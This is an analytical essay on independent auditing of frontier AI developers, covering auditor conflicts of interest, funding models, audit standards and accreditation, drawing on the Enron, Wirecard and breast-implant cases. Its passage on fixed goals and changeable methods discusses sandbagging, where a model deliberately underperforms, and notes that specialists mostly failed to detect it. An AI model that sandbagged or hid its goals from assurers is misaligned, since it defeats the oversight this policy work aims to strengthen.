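Financial auditing has tougher rules than Gujarat had, and its failures show where those rules fall short. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. In early 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, collapsed in 2002.

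Andersen lost everything, so the inequality should have favoured honesty. But the partners who dealt with Enron had careers tied to that one enormous client, while the eventual loss fell on tens of thousands of colleagues. A limit on revenue from one client would not have helped, because Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The same could happen at a large consulting firm that audits an AI developer, if the developer supplies little of the firm's revenue but is the only client of the team working inside the developer.

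Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked a bank in Singapore directly whether it held a large part of the money, and had relied instead on documents from a trustee and Wirecard. An AI auditor would be doing something similar if it accepted a developer's summary of its training logs without seeing the logs.

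Another accounting firm, KPMG, helped expose the problem. Wirecard's supervisory board hired it for a special investigation, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify the cash. Wirecard was paying KPMG too, but KPMG had a specific question to answer, had no earlier opinions of its own to defend, and was working amid intense public suspicion of the company. An AI developer's board could hire a second assurer in the same way when a serious doubt arises, even if nobody has yet found a better way to pay for routine audits.

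### Conflict-of-interest rules in a small field

Brundage and colleagues want to apply most of finance's independence rules to AI. Each rule would exclude people or organisations from a field that has few to spare.

Limiting how much of its revenue an assurer can get from one client ensures that it has plenty of other business to lose if someone catches it being lenient. In finance, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An assurer whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least ten clients to meet a 10% limit and seven to meet a 15% limit. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, and one of those, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. An assurer that audited all six for equal fees and did no other work would get about 17% of its revenue from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that assurers could stay under the limit by taking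 on other work.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has a stricter rule. According to its *We are committed to transparency*, it takes at most 10% of its annual revenue from all for-profit AI developers combined. A group with that rule would need at least $10 million in annual revenue to accept a single $1 million audit, and raising that much is hard without donors.

A ban on consulting for auditees addresses the problem Andersen had at Enron. It would also affect Accenture's assessment of Anthropic. NPR reports that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools. The press releases about the assessment did not mention that relationship. Helping companies adopt AI is probably worth far more to large consulting firms than auditing a few developers, so many might give up the audits if they had to choose.

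Cooling-off periods cover moves between developers and assurers in both directions. Someone who has just left a developer may go easy on old colleagues, and someone who hopes to join one may go easy on a future employer. The prospect of that future job is part of F, and it can be worth a lot. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) compares the flow of outside experts into AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and industry. He writes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science.

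A long cooling-off period would shut out the people who know most about how developers currently train models. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A bar on later moves to developers would also make evaluation jobs less attractive. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR already struggles to hire enough researchers despite its recent fundraising.

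Rules on equity matter because many AI experts own shares in developers. An auditor with $5 million in a company's shares would lose $100,000 if a harsh report lowered their value by 2%. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding any direct stake in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Former employees can't always comply by selling, since many developers are private and their shares are hard to sell quickly. A smaller problem is that an auditor with an ordinary pension may own a little of Google through index funds without choosing to.

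Rotation limits how much future work an assurer can lose. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of audit firms when Congress was debating Sarbanes-Oxley, but the requirement did not become law. American rules require a new lead partner every five years, while the European Union generally requires public companies to change audit firms after ten. Rotation is a poor fit for AI at present. If only three organisations can judge whether a model is hiding its goals, each will expect to return to the same developer before long, so it still has future work to protect. Every change also requires a new team to learn systems the old one already understood.

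Together, these rules could exclude most of the field. If 100 people could lead an audit of a particular developer, and each of four rules independently excluded a fifth of them, only about 41 would remain. In practice the exclusions probably overlap more, since former employees are also the people most likely to own shares, so more than 41 might remain. But the example shows why Brundage and colleagues allow exceptions, as long as the assurer justifies and prominently discloses them.

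### Who funds the assurers now

METR runs on donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written that METR was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

METR still uses a large amount of free computing credit from the companies it assesses. It has said that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. According to NPR, it also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff. An assurer funded by donations therefore still has a reason to avoid upsetting the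 companies it assesses. METR could buy its own credits for public models, but it cannot get access to an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

Transluce is also a non-profit, but it said in an appeal for donations that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it hoped to turn this into a sustainable business. It takes no payment from OpenAI for its embedded assessment, though Transluce says that OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Apollo Research has been changing from a non-profit into a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for investors but must also pursue a stated public purpose. Apollo's incentives will therefore depend more on who its customers are.

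Commercial assurers have more direct conflicts. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's assessment itself, but would prefer funding to come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Vals AI, a start-up that tests models on industry tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will expect it to grow, and developers are obvious customers. A takeover can also be worth more to an assurer than any fee. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but an assurer that wanted such an offer would have a strong reason to please the potential buyer.

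Even an assurer that takes no fees may have to accept poor terms. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio received four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and that only a legal mandate would change this.

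### Other ways to pay

Philanthropy has paid for much of the most independent work so far. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. That would pay for many audits, but donors can stop giving and may have their own opinions. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Donors who worry about AI could also reward alarming findings, which would bias an assurer towards harshness. METR's record shows no obvious bias of this kind, since it has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low.

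An industry levy would be larger and steadier. A charge of 0.1% on a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would raise $20 million a year, enough for up to twenty AAL-2 audits at the paper's minimum price of $1 million. But a levy would not make assurers independent if developers ran the fund, because developers could still favour lenient assurers as a group. The people who collect the money should therefore have no say in which assurer examines which company.

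A public body could choose the assurer at random from the few organisations competent in each subject, and set the fee in advance. Drawing from everyone qualified would work badly while assurers specialise, because a team that studies deception might be assigned a virology audit. Selection by a public body would remove most of the developer's influence but add the government's. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC, and an agency that shared his view might not choose demanding assurers.

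Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but the argument is sound for ordinary losses, though much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose a policy pays out at most $1 billion and there is a 1% chance of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million and will base its spending on audits on that smaller figure. Insurers are therefore better suited to paying for checks on data theft and faulty products than for checks on biological weapons or loss of control.

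The paper recommends none of these models because there is little evidence on how well they work. Gujarat's later experience suggests that who chooses the auditor and sets the fee may matter more than who pays. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes how the state extended the reform in 2015. Plants still pay for their own audits, but at a fixed price, and software assigns the auditor at random, so even the regulator has no say in the choice. AI developers could likewise keep paying for audits if they gave up control over the choice of auditor and the fee.

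Gujarat's reform had unusual help. 3ie, which funded part of the research, credits court supervision, citizen activism and broad agreement, even among the plants and auditors, that the old system was not working. Anthropic's support for pooled funding is a start towards similar agreement in AI, but no court or regulator can yet make every developer accept an assurer it did not choose.

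## How audit standards are developed

Even an assurer picked at random by a public body has to decide what to test, how thoroughly to test it and what counts as a failure. If each assurer decides these things alone, the audit opinion depends heavily on who signs it. Standards settle these questions in advance. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), of the research institute RAND, found that no standards existed for evaluations of general-purpose AI and proposed a taskforce to write some. Several groups have since started writing standards, but most of what they have produced is voluntary guidance.

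### Criteria and audit standards

In financial auditing, accounting standards govern how a company prepares its accounts, and auditing standards govern how the auditor checks them. AI needs both kinds of standard. For example, a rule that developers must test every model for help with biological weapons before release is a criterion for the developer. A rule that the assurer must repeat at least a tenth of those tests itself is an audit standard. An assurer can follow the audit standard and find that the developer failed the criterion, or break the standard when auditing a developer that met it.

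Frontier AI lacks both complete standards for how to carry out an audit and agreed criteria to audit against, and the criteria are in a worse state. The general assurance standard ISAE 3000 covers how to accept a job, gather evidence and word a conclusion on almost any subject, but not how many attempts to give a model before concluding that it can't do something. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the audit firm BABL AI, is therefore about half right in arguing that ISAE 3000 already provides the framework and that only "the right content" is lacking. As for the criteria, developers view risks differently and nobody has standardised the measures, which makes audit results hard to compare, as *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* points out.

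### How a weak policy passes an audit

Without outside criteria, an assurer usually uses the company's own policy instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades such policies against a rubric, and gives one developer 25% for its commitments on having third parties replicate its evaluations. In its policy, the developer promises outside testing of safeguards only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it and if high-quality testing is available, and does not explicitly promise that anyone will replicate its evaluations.

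Audits that only compare a company's conduct with its own policy give companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer's policy requires outside testing only when the developer deems it warranted, and the developer releases ten models without ever deeming it so. An assurer will find no breach, and can honestly sign an opinion that the developer followed its policy in all ten cases. A company that promised outside testing for every model and did it for nine out of ten would get a worse opinion.

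Brundage and colleagues would avoid this by having assurers judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own policies. In their opinion on the lax developer, assurers could then conclude that it followed its policy but that the policy falls short of best practice on outside testing. They can reach the second conclusion only if someone has written the best practice down.

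### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

The best-known formal standard for AI developers is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certified company must have an AI policy, clearly assign responsibility for it, assess risks and effects on the public, audit itself, and correct the faults it finds. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that issue the certificates.

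A certificate attests that this system exists and that the company uses it, not that any model is safe. The standard sets no limit on how much a model may help a novice with a biological weapon, and the company decides how much risk to accept. One developer might halt a release if the model raised novices' scores by ten percentage points, and another only at fifty, yet both could hold the same certificate.

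An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful to an assurer. A company with orderly records of who approved what is easier to audit, and one that can't meet the standard probably can't show that it followed a more demanding policy either. But a customer who sees "certified for AI" on a website may mistake this for an assessment of the product.

### Formal standards bodies

JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, developed ISO/IEC 42001. The committee's members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI. They send experts, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the outcome. Members first vote on whether to take up a proposal. A working group then writes drafts, the committee comments on them, and the members vote on a near-final text.

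That text needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. The second condition is usually harder to meet. If 30 members vote and 22 are in favour, the draft has 73% support but still fails, because eight votes against are more than a quarter. A fairly small group of countries can therefore block a draft until its wording is loosened, which is one reason formal standards tend to describe processes and avoid thresholds.

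ISO estimates that the whole procedure takes about three years. A standard proposed in late 2023 and approved by members in late 2026 would have been proposed before developers released models that reason at length in writing before they answer. Checking that written reasoning is now a large part of an assurer's work.

The European Union gives formal standards more legal force. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to produce these standards for the EU's AI Act by April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text, national standards bodies comment and vote, and the Commission decides whether to publish a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

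JTC 21 missed the deadline by a long way. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from early December, reports that the Commission has published the reference to the first of the standards, EN 18286. It is a quality management standard, so like ISO/IEC 42001 it concerns how a company organises its work. It applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, not to frontier models as such.

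The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems to give the standards time to be finished, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The rules for uses such as employment and policing will apply from December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Any legislature that makes audits compulsory but leaves their content to a committee risks a similar delay.

A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), so JTC 21 was not unusually slow. The Commission wants to reduce the average to four years. Its proposal includes clearer deadlines and clarifies the role of "common specifications", a back-up for when full standards aren't ready. Faster drafting could worsen transparency, since it leaves outsiders less time to notice who is shaping the text. The European Ombudsman,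 who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has already asked the Commission to make the writing of the AI standards more transparent, a request announced on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Europe has also tried a quicker approach, having independent experts write its code of practice for general-purpose models in under a year. But the code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice, and its drafters left much of the detail of an evaluator's job for later. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be.

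### Government institutes

Government institutes can publish faster because they do not need a vote to approve a document. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, typically issues a draft, collects public comments and then decides what to change. Its guidance is not binding unless a law or contract refers to it.

Institutes from different countries also have to agree with each other. The network of AI institutes set up in November 2024 has the EU and nine countries as members, including the UK and the US. In July 2026 it issued advice for outside evaluators in the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The document covers automated evaluations, in which software puts questions to a model and marks the answers, and refers readers to NIST's guidance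 on the same subject. It leaves out red teaming and tests of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). These are large omissions, because assurers find out whether a safeguard works by deliberately attacking it, as red teams do, and because the Hugging Face attack came from agents.

The network agreed on the easier questions first. UK AISI's summary of the network's earlier discussions lists the points of consensus, including that evaluators should specify an evaluation's purpose before building it and that others should in principle be able to repeat it. Members have been writing separately about harder questions. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute favours as much openness as possible about methods, while withholding details such as weapons-related test questions, and the French institute has written about what to prioritise when time and staff are short.

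An institute can also standardise a test by running it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST scheme that tests models on blind data. Every developer faces the same test and none can prepare for the exact questions, without anyone having to agree on a general rule. The scores are comparable, but an assurer would still need a criterion for an acceptable score.

### Standards by developers and by assurers

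The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its guidance on third-party assessments, Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes what its member firms do. Outside assessors may confirm a developer's claims, add independence to the methods or supply expertise that the company lacks. The guidance recommends using them in these ways "where appropriate", and the developer decides when that is. The guidance could help a company arrange a good assessment if it wants one, but an assurer couldn't use it to fail a company that doesn't.

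Evaluators have written standards for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's invitation to its launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes these organisations as working in the public interest. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has published an account of how it meets each part.

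| What AEF-1 covers | How SecureBio meets it |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and safeguards; also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training; reports publicly if its access was too limited |
| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes asks for money to cover costs, but never money that depends on the results; discloses funding, or the lack of it, in every public report |
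| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its own methods; controls the analysis and the write-up of its public reports; lets the developer point out confidential business information |
| Methods and results | Publishes which evaluations it ran, with what tools and settings, the results, and how long it had access |
| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property; does not let developers redact a result because it is unfavourable; says whether redactions affect the conclusions |

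*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that anyone who directly owns equity in the developer, or whose immediate family does, must stay out of the evaluation. This is stricter than the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, who would bar only lead auditors and have others disclose their holdings.

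AEF-1 is the closest thing frontier AI has to an audit standard, but it binds only evaluators. An evaluator can promise to ask for an unfiltered model and enough time, but the developer can refuse both. The evaluator then has to disclose the refusal or turn down the work. SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra show how little a standard can do when the developer hasn't signed it.

Adopting AEF-1 doesn't make all of an assurer's work independent. SecureBio follows AEF-1's principles for "every model assessment", but it is also reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report on terms that require Anthropic's approval before publication. This isn't necessarily a breach, because reviewing a company's report may not count as a model assessment. But a reader who knows that SecureBio has adopted AEF-1 could easily assume that it has the same freedom to publish this review.

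Kalkar and colleagues argue that an assurer can't credibly certify its own methods, and propose that a separate body set the minimum requirements. They too have an interest in the matter, since they work for organisations in the evaluation business. But their argument still holds for AEF-1, whose authors decide both what it requires and whether they have met it.

Evaluators have also helped to write criteria for developers. Staff of METR and SecureBio co-wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what a developer should report about its chemical and biological tests: what they measure, how the developer ran them and how the results affected its decisions. An assurer could check a system card against STREAM fairly quickly. A complete report would make the rest of the audit easier, but it would not establish that the model is safe, because a developer can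 report a poor test in full.

### Private standards with public approval

Brundage and colleagues prefer that a non-profit body write the standards at the speed of the private sector and that the government give final approval. American financial auditing works this way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit, writes the standards for auditors of public companies, and they take effect only if the Securities and Exchange Commission approves them.

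Government approval gives the rules a legitimacy that AEF-1 lacks, and a government can reject a weak draft without having the expertise to write a good one. The argument that this model is fast is less convincing. The PCAOB first consulted the public on its new standard for quality control inside audit firms in December 2019, and the SEC approved the standard in September 2024. An AI body based on the PCAOB would have to work several times faster.

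Work on standards for AI audits would have to start soon. An Illinois law makes yearly audits compulsory from 2028 and refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which exist for accountants but not for AI auditors.

### From a habit to a clause

The requirement to test the version that the public will use, for example, began as good practice among evaluators. SecureBio's wording, "as close to their deployment configuration as possible", is a reasonable promise, but another assurer couldn't check whether SecureBio had kept it, because nobody has defined "possible".

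Kalkar and colleagues go further. They want each finding to cover a defined system, including its version, components and important connections to other software, and they want a new assessment when an updated version comes into use. A developer commenting on this draft would object that it sometimes changes a model's standing instructions every week and can't buy 52 audits a year. The drafters would probably respond by limiting the duty to "material" changes. That would make the duty affordable but bring back the vagueness, since the developer could argue that no change was material.

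An auditable clause has to name the evidence that would show compliance. For example, UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires people who build evaluations for the institute to show that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one sample of the new test, and to put the log file that proves it in a specified folder. A reviewer can then check whether the file is there.

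Written in that style, the version requirement might become:

*The assurer must record the model version, standing instructions, tools and filters on each day of testing. Within five working days of release, it must compare them with the system in public use and keep the log. The report must list every difference. If the model version has changed, or a filter has been removed or loosened, the assurer must repeat the affected tests or withdraw the opinion.*

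This invented clause is much easier to check. Two assurers with the same log should nearly always agree on whether the developer's system had changed, and a third person could catch an assurer who skipped the comparison. Before adopting the clause, a committee could check whether assurers agree by giving several teams the clause and a set of real logs. But the clause has lost some coverage, because it requires new tests when a filter changes but not when the developer connects the model to a powerful new tool, which could matter far more.

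### Detailed rules and loose ones

Another rule could close that gap, and a further rule could close the next. Standards grow this way, but people who want to evade them learn what the rules cover. American accounting rules once let a company keep certain partnerships off its books if outsiders supplied at least 3% of the capital, and Enron designed partnerships around that threshold to hide its debts. An AI developer subject to a rule about "the model version" could likewise keep the version unchanged and send half its users to a different model.

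Box-ticking is the milder form of the same problem. An honest assurer with an eighty-item checklist and three weeks to finish may complete every item but never follow up the unusual transcript that would have exposed a fault. The first challenge Brundage and colleagues list is the risk of a "checkbox exercise". Kalkar and colleagues expect commercial pressure to encourage box-ticking, because a checklist is cheap to sell.

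Loose rules have the opposite weakness. If a standard requires only "appropriate" tests, assurers will reach different conclusions, and a developer can look for the one it likes. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another that would give it.

This kind of shopping works even if every assurer is honest. Suppose each assurer has a 30% chance of accepting a weak claim under a loose standard. A developer that approaches one assurer gets a favourable opinion 30% of the time. If it can quietly approach five, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A tighter standard that cut each assurer's chance of accepting to 5% would lower the chance with five to about 23%. Even with good rules, then, a developer that is free to keep asking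 has a fair chance of success. Requiring developers to disclose every assurer they approached would help, because readers would give a favourable opinion much less weight if they knew that four other assurers had declined.

### Fixed goals and changeable methods

The usual proposal is to fix the goal and let the methods change. Brundage and colleagues want a standardised process in which auditors choose their own methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. Kalkar and colleagues would separate criteria that assurers can already measure reliably from those they can't, and phase in further duties as methods improve.

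The version requirement is well suited to a rule that sets a goal and leaves the details to a separate list. The goal would be that an opinion describes the system people are using. The list would set out what to compare: the version, the instructions, the filters and, from next year, the tools and the routing. A small technical group could revise it twice a year. A developer that sent half its users to another model would break the rule even if the list didn't yet include routing, because the opinion would not describe the system those users were using.

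The arrangement works less well for sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. A standard could require assurers to establish whether this is happening, but the specialists in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game mostly failed to do so, and no choice of method would have let an assurer succeed. If the standard requires it anyway, assurers will run whatever test is customary and report that they found nothing. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly propose requiring assurers to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. An assurer might then state in its opinion that the model scored low and that nobody can yet rule out sandbagging, which is true even though buyers won't like it.

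Letting assurers choose their methods also lets developers shop again for the assurer whose methods are gentlest. Other fields limit this by requiring proof that a method works. Kalkar and colleagues cite American drug regulators, who call for data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose, and nuclear regulators, who compare a computer model's predictions with experiments. The AI equivalent would be a trial on models with planted faults. An assurer could use any method that, for example, found at least as many faults as the best existing method, with no more false alarms. This wouldn't work for judgements of overall risk, which have no known right answer.

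Someone also has to keep the list of methods current. The AI Act sets goals in law and leaves methods to standards, yet Europe still waited more than three years for its first standard. This split saves time only if a small group can change the methods without another round of national votes. That would give the group considerable power, and developers would want seats on it.

Standards that set fixed goals and rely on tested methods still seem the best available option for claims about what a specific model can do. For company-wide claims, where nobody can test the method, detailed rules on evidence (whom to interview, which logs to keep, what to do when the company refuses a request) probably protect readers better than letting auditors choose their own methods.

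### Standards under way in late 2026

The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their internal controls work as intended. The one-page document contains no detailed technical standards for what the auditor must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

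On 3 December, the White House said that the companies will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These internal standards are criteria, and the White House statement mentions no audit standard. It is unclear whether the companies are writing one.

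An auditor starting work on 1 January may have no agreed criteria for a month, which is odd because an audit should begin with requirements that already exist. The auditor could spend January learning the company's systems, so the gap might not do much harm. It would be worse if the auditor helped write the internal standards during that month, because it would later be checking its own work. Since each company sets its own controls, a company with modest controls that work as intended could get a better report than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail.

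Commercial auditors have noticed the missing rules. Desai (2026), discussing who audits the AI auditors in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor similarly calls for rules that protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both auditors would gain from a standard that established firms can meet and newcomers can't, but the point about undercutting is right. Under the accord's published terms, one signatory could hire a team for a year and another could buy a three-week review, and both could announce in January that they had an external auditor.

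## How assurers are accredited and supervised

A standard is of little use if anyone can claim to apply it. One body has to check that assurers are competent and honest enough to do the work, and another has to supervise that body. Older industries do this in several ways, and the AI field has so far borrowed parts of most of them.

### Who checks the checker

A certification body such as BSI audits developers that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which attests that a developer has an orderly management system for its AI work. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, assesses BSI. Accreditation bodies from other countries then assess UKAS against ISO/IEC 17011, a process UKAS calls peer evaluation. Participating countries treat each other's accredited certificates as technically equivalent. Since 1 January 2026, a single organisation called Global ACI has managed these arrangements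 worldwide, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, said in a notice that the German government would decide on joining only after changes to Global ACI's founding documents.

The chain therefore ends with accreditation bodies that check each other. This has some merit, because peers know the job and a body that lets its standards slip can lose recognition abroad. But each evaluator will be evaluated in turn, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Mutual acceptance also means that a developer could get certified in whichever country has the weakest checks, and the certificate would count just as much.

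Each step is also further removed from the model. BSI examines how the developer manages its work, UKAS examines how BSI audits, and UKAS's foreign peers examine how UKAS assesses, but none of them has to check whether the model helps a novice make a biological weapon.

Accrediting organisations is one way to oversee assurers. A scheme can instead certify individual auditors, a state can designate or register assurers itself, or a regulator can inspect finished audits, as the PCAOB does in American finance.

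| Scheme | Entry test | Continuing checks | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 | UKAS assesses procedures and staff, and watches some audits | Regular surveillance and reassessment | No longer meeting the standard |
| EU notified body | A national authority checks competence, independence and insurance; other countries and the Commission may object | Monitoring by the national authority; the Commission may investigate | No longer meeting the requirements, or failing in its duties |
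| Certification of individuals | Usually training, experience and an exam | Usually further training and periodic renewal | Usually a lapse in competence or a breach of the code of ethics |
| California's register of AI auditors | Supplying information and paying a fee | Complaints; updates within 90 days of a material change | Any violation of the act, after notice and a chance to correct or contest it |
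| California's IVO designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | A yearly report by the IVO | Procedures due by the same date, covering matters such as conflicts of interest and false statements |
| PCAOB | Registration, which the board must approve | Inspections every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for others | Breaking the law or the board's rules, or refusing to cooperate |

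### Accrediting organisations

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces many of the ISO/IEC 42006 clauses in a form for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors must also complete 24 hours of training and, within the past five years, have spent at least ten days auditing management systems or taken part in three such audits.

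These rules test auditing experience more than knowledge of AI. An information security auditor with one year of AI work could qualify without ever having tried to get a dangerous answer out of a model, while an evaluator at METR who has spent years doing that could fail for having too few audit days. The standard covers only certification to ISO/IEC 42001, so METR doesn't need to meet it. But if a government required this accreditation for frontier audits, it would admit many certification bodies and exclude some of the people best able to examine a model.

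Other clauses would be worth copying. A certification body may not sell its clients consulting on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Its certificates must state that they do not authorise the client to label its products as certified. Before an audit, the body must ask whether the client will withhold confidential material, such as source code, and decide whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead until they agree on access. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are looser, since OpenAI may withhold material and Apollo then explains how this limited its conclusions.

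The insurance clause would be harder to apply to frontier developers. A certification body needs insurance, or some equivalent, in proportion to the client's annual revenue. A small non-profit might struggle to arrange this for a client with revenue in the tens of billions.

UKAS has accredited several bodies to certify AI management systems. In a notice from about September 2025, it named seven bodies in its first group, including Schellman, and said that 12 more were applying. It was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI was the first to receive UKAS accreditation, which it announced in November 2025 (BSI, 2025), and it already held the Dutch equivalent. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March 2026, and LRQA has also been accepted. This is the most developed part of AI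 accreditation, but it covers only management systems.

European Union law requires some manufacturers of products such as medical devices to get approval from a notified body, a private or public assessor that a member state has designated. The AI Act also uses notified bodies, mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval. Most other providers of high-risk systems may assess their own systems, and the act does not require a notified body to approve a model just because it is a frontier model.

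The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved kind, despite oversight by a designated assurer. This notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and always gave notice. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in the *Schmitt* case, TÜV Rheinland never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. The court held that the law then in force imposed no general duty to do these things, although a notified body had to act on signs that a device might not comply. EU law now requires unannounced visits to device makers at least once every five years. A supervisor can hold an assurer only to written duties, so recognising AI assurers before settling what an audit must include risks repeating this mistake.

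### Certifying individuals

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered certifying individuals, certifying the processes that assurers use, and accrediting assurance firms. It chose to start with individuals. It thought the market was too young for the other two, because firms offer such varied services that general requirements would be hard to write, and there are few standards to assess them against. Certifying a process, such as a bias audit, could be slow and expensive. Certification under one comparable cybersecurity scheme takes six months to a year on average. A certificate might also lead people to think experts agree on a method when they don't, and could discourage firms from improving it.

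The roadmap asks a consortium of professional and standards bodies to spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurers need. A certification or registration scheme would follow, possibly starting with auditors. The roadmap doesn't propose licensing auditors immediately, which it says may be premature. It is unclear how much of the first-year work, if any, the consortium had finished by early December 2026.

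In September 2025 the government found no relevant certificates from UKAS-accredited organisations. PECB (2026), a private company, says that in August it became the first body UKAS has accredited to certify people who implement and audit AI management systems. Like BSI's accreditation, this concerns how companies organise their work.

There is a stronger case for a profession than the one the roadmap makes. Removing a person's right to practise penalises whoever signed the opinion, whereas when Arthur Andersen collapsed, most of the loss fell on colleagues who had nothing to do with Enron. The threat of losing that right also gives junior auditors a reason to refuse an improper instruction, since they could find another employer more easily than another profession.

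Licensing individual auditors is not enough, since Arthur Andersen's partners were licensed accountants and the firm still approved Enron's misleading accounts. Individual certification also fits frontier AI audits poorly because no one person has all the skills they require. A certificate for lead auditors would be the most useful place to start, if the exam tested how well candidates weigh specialists' caveats.

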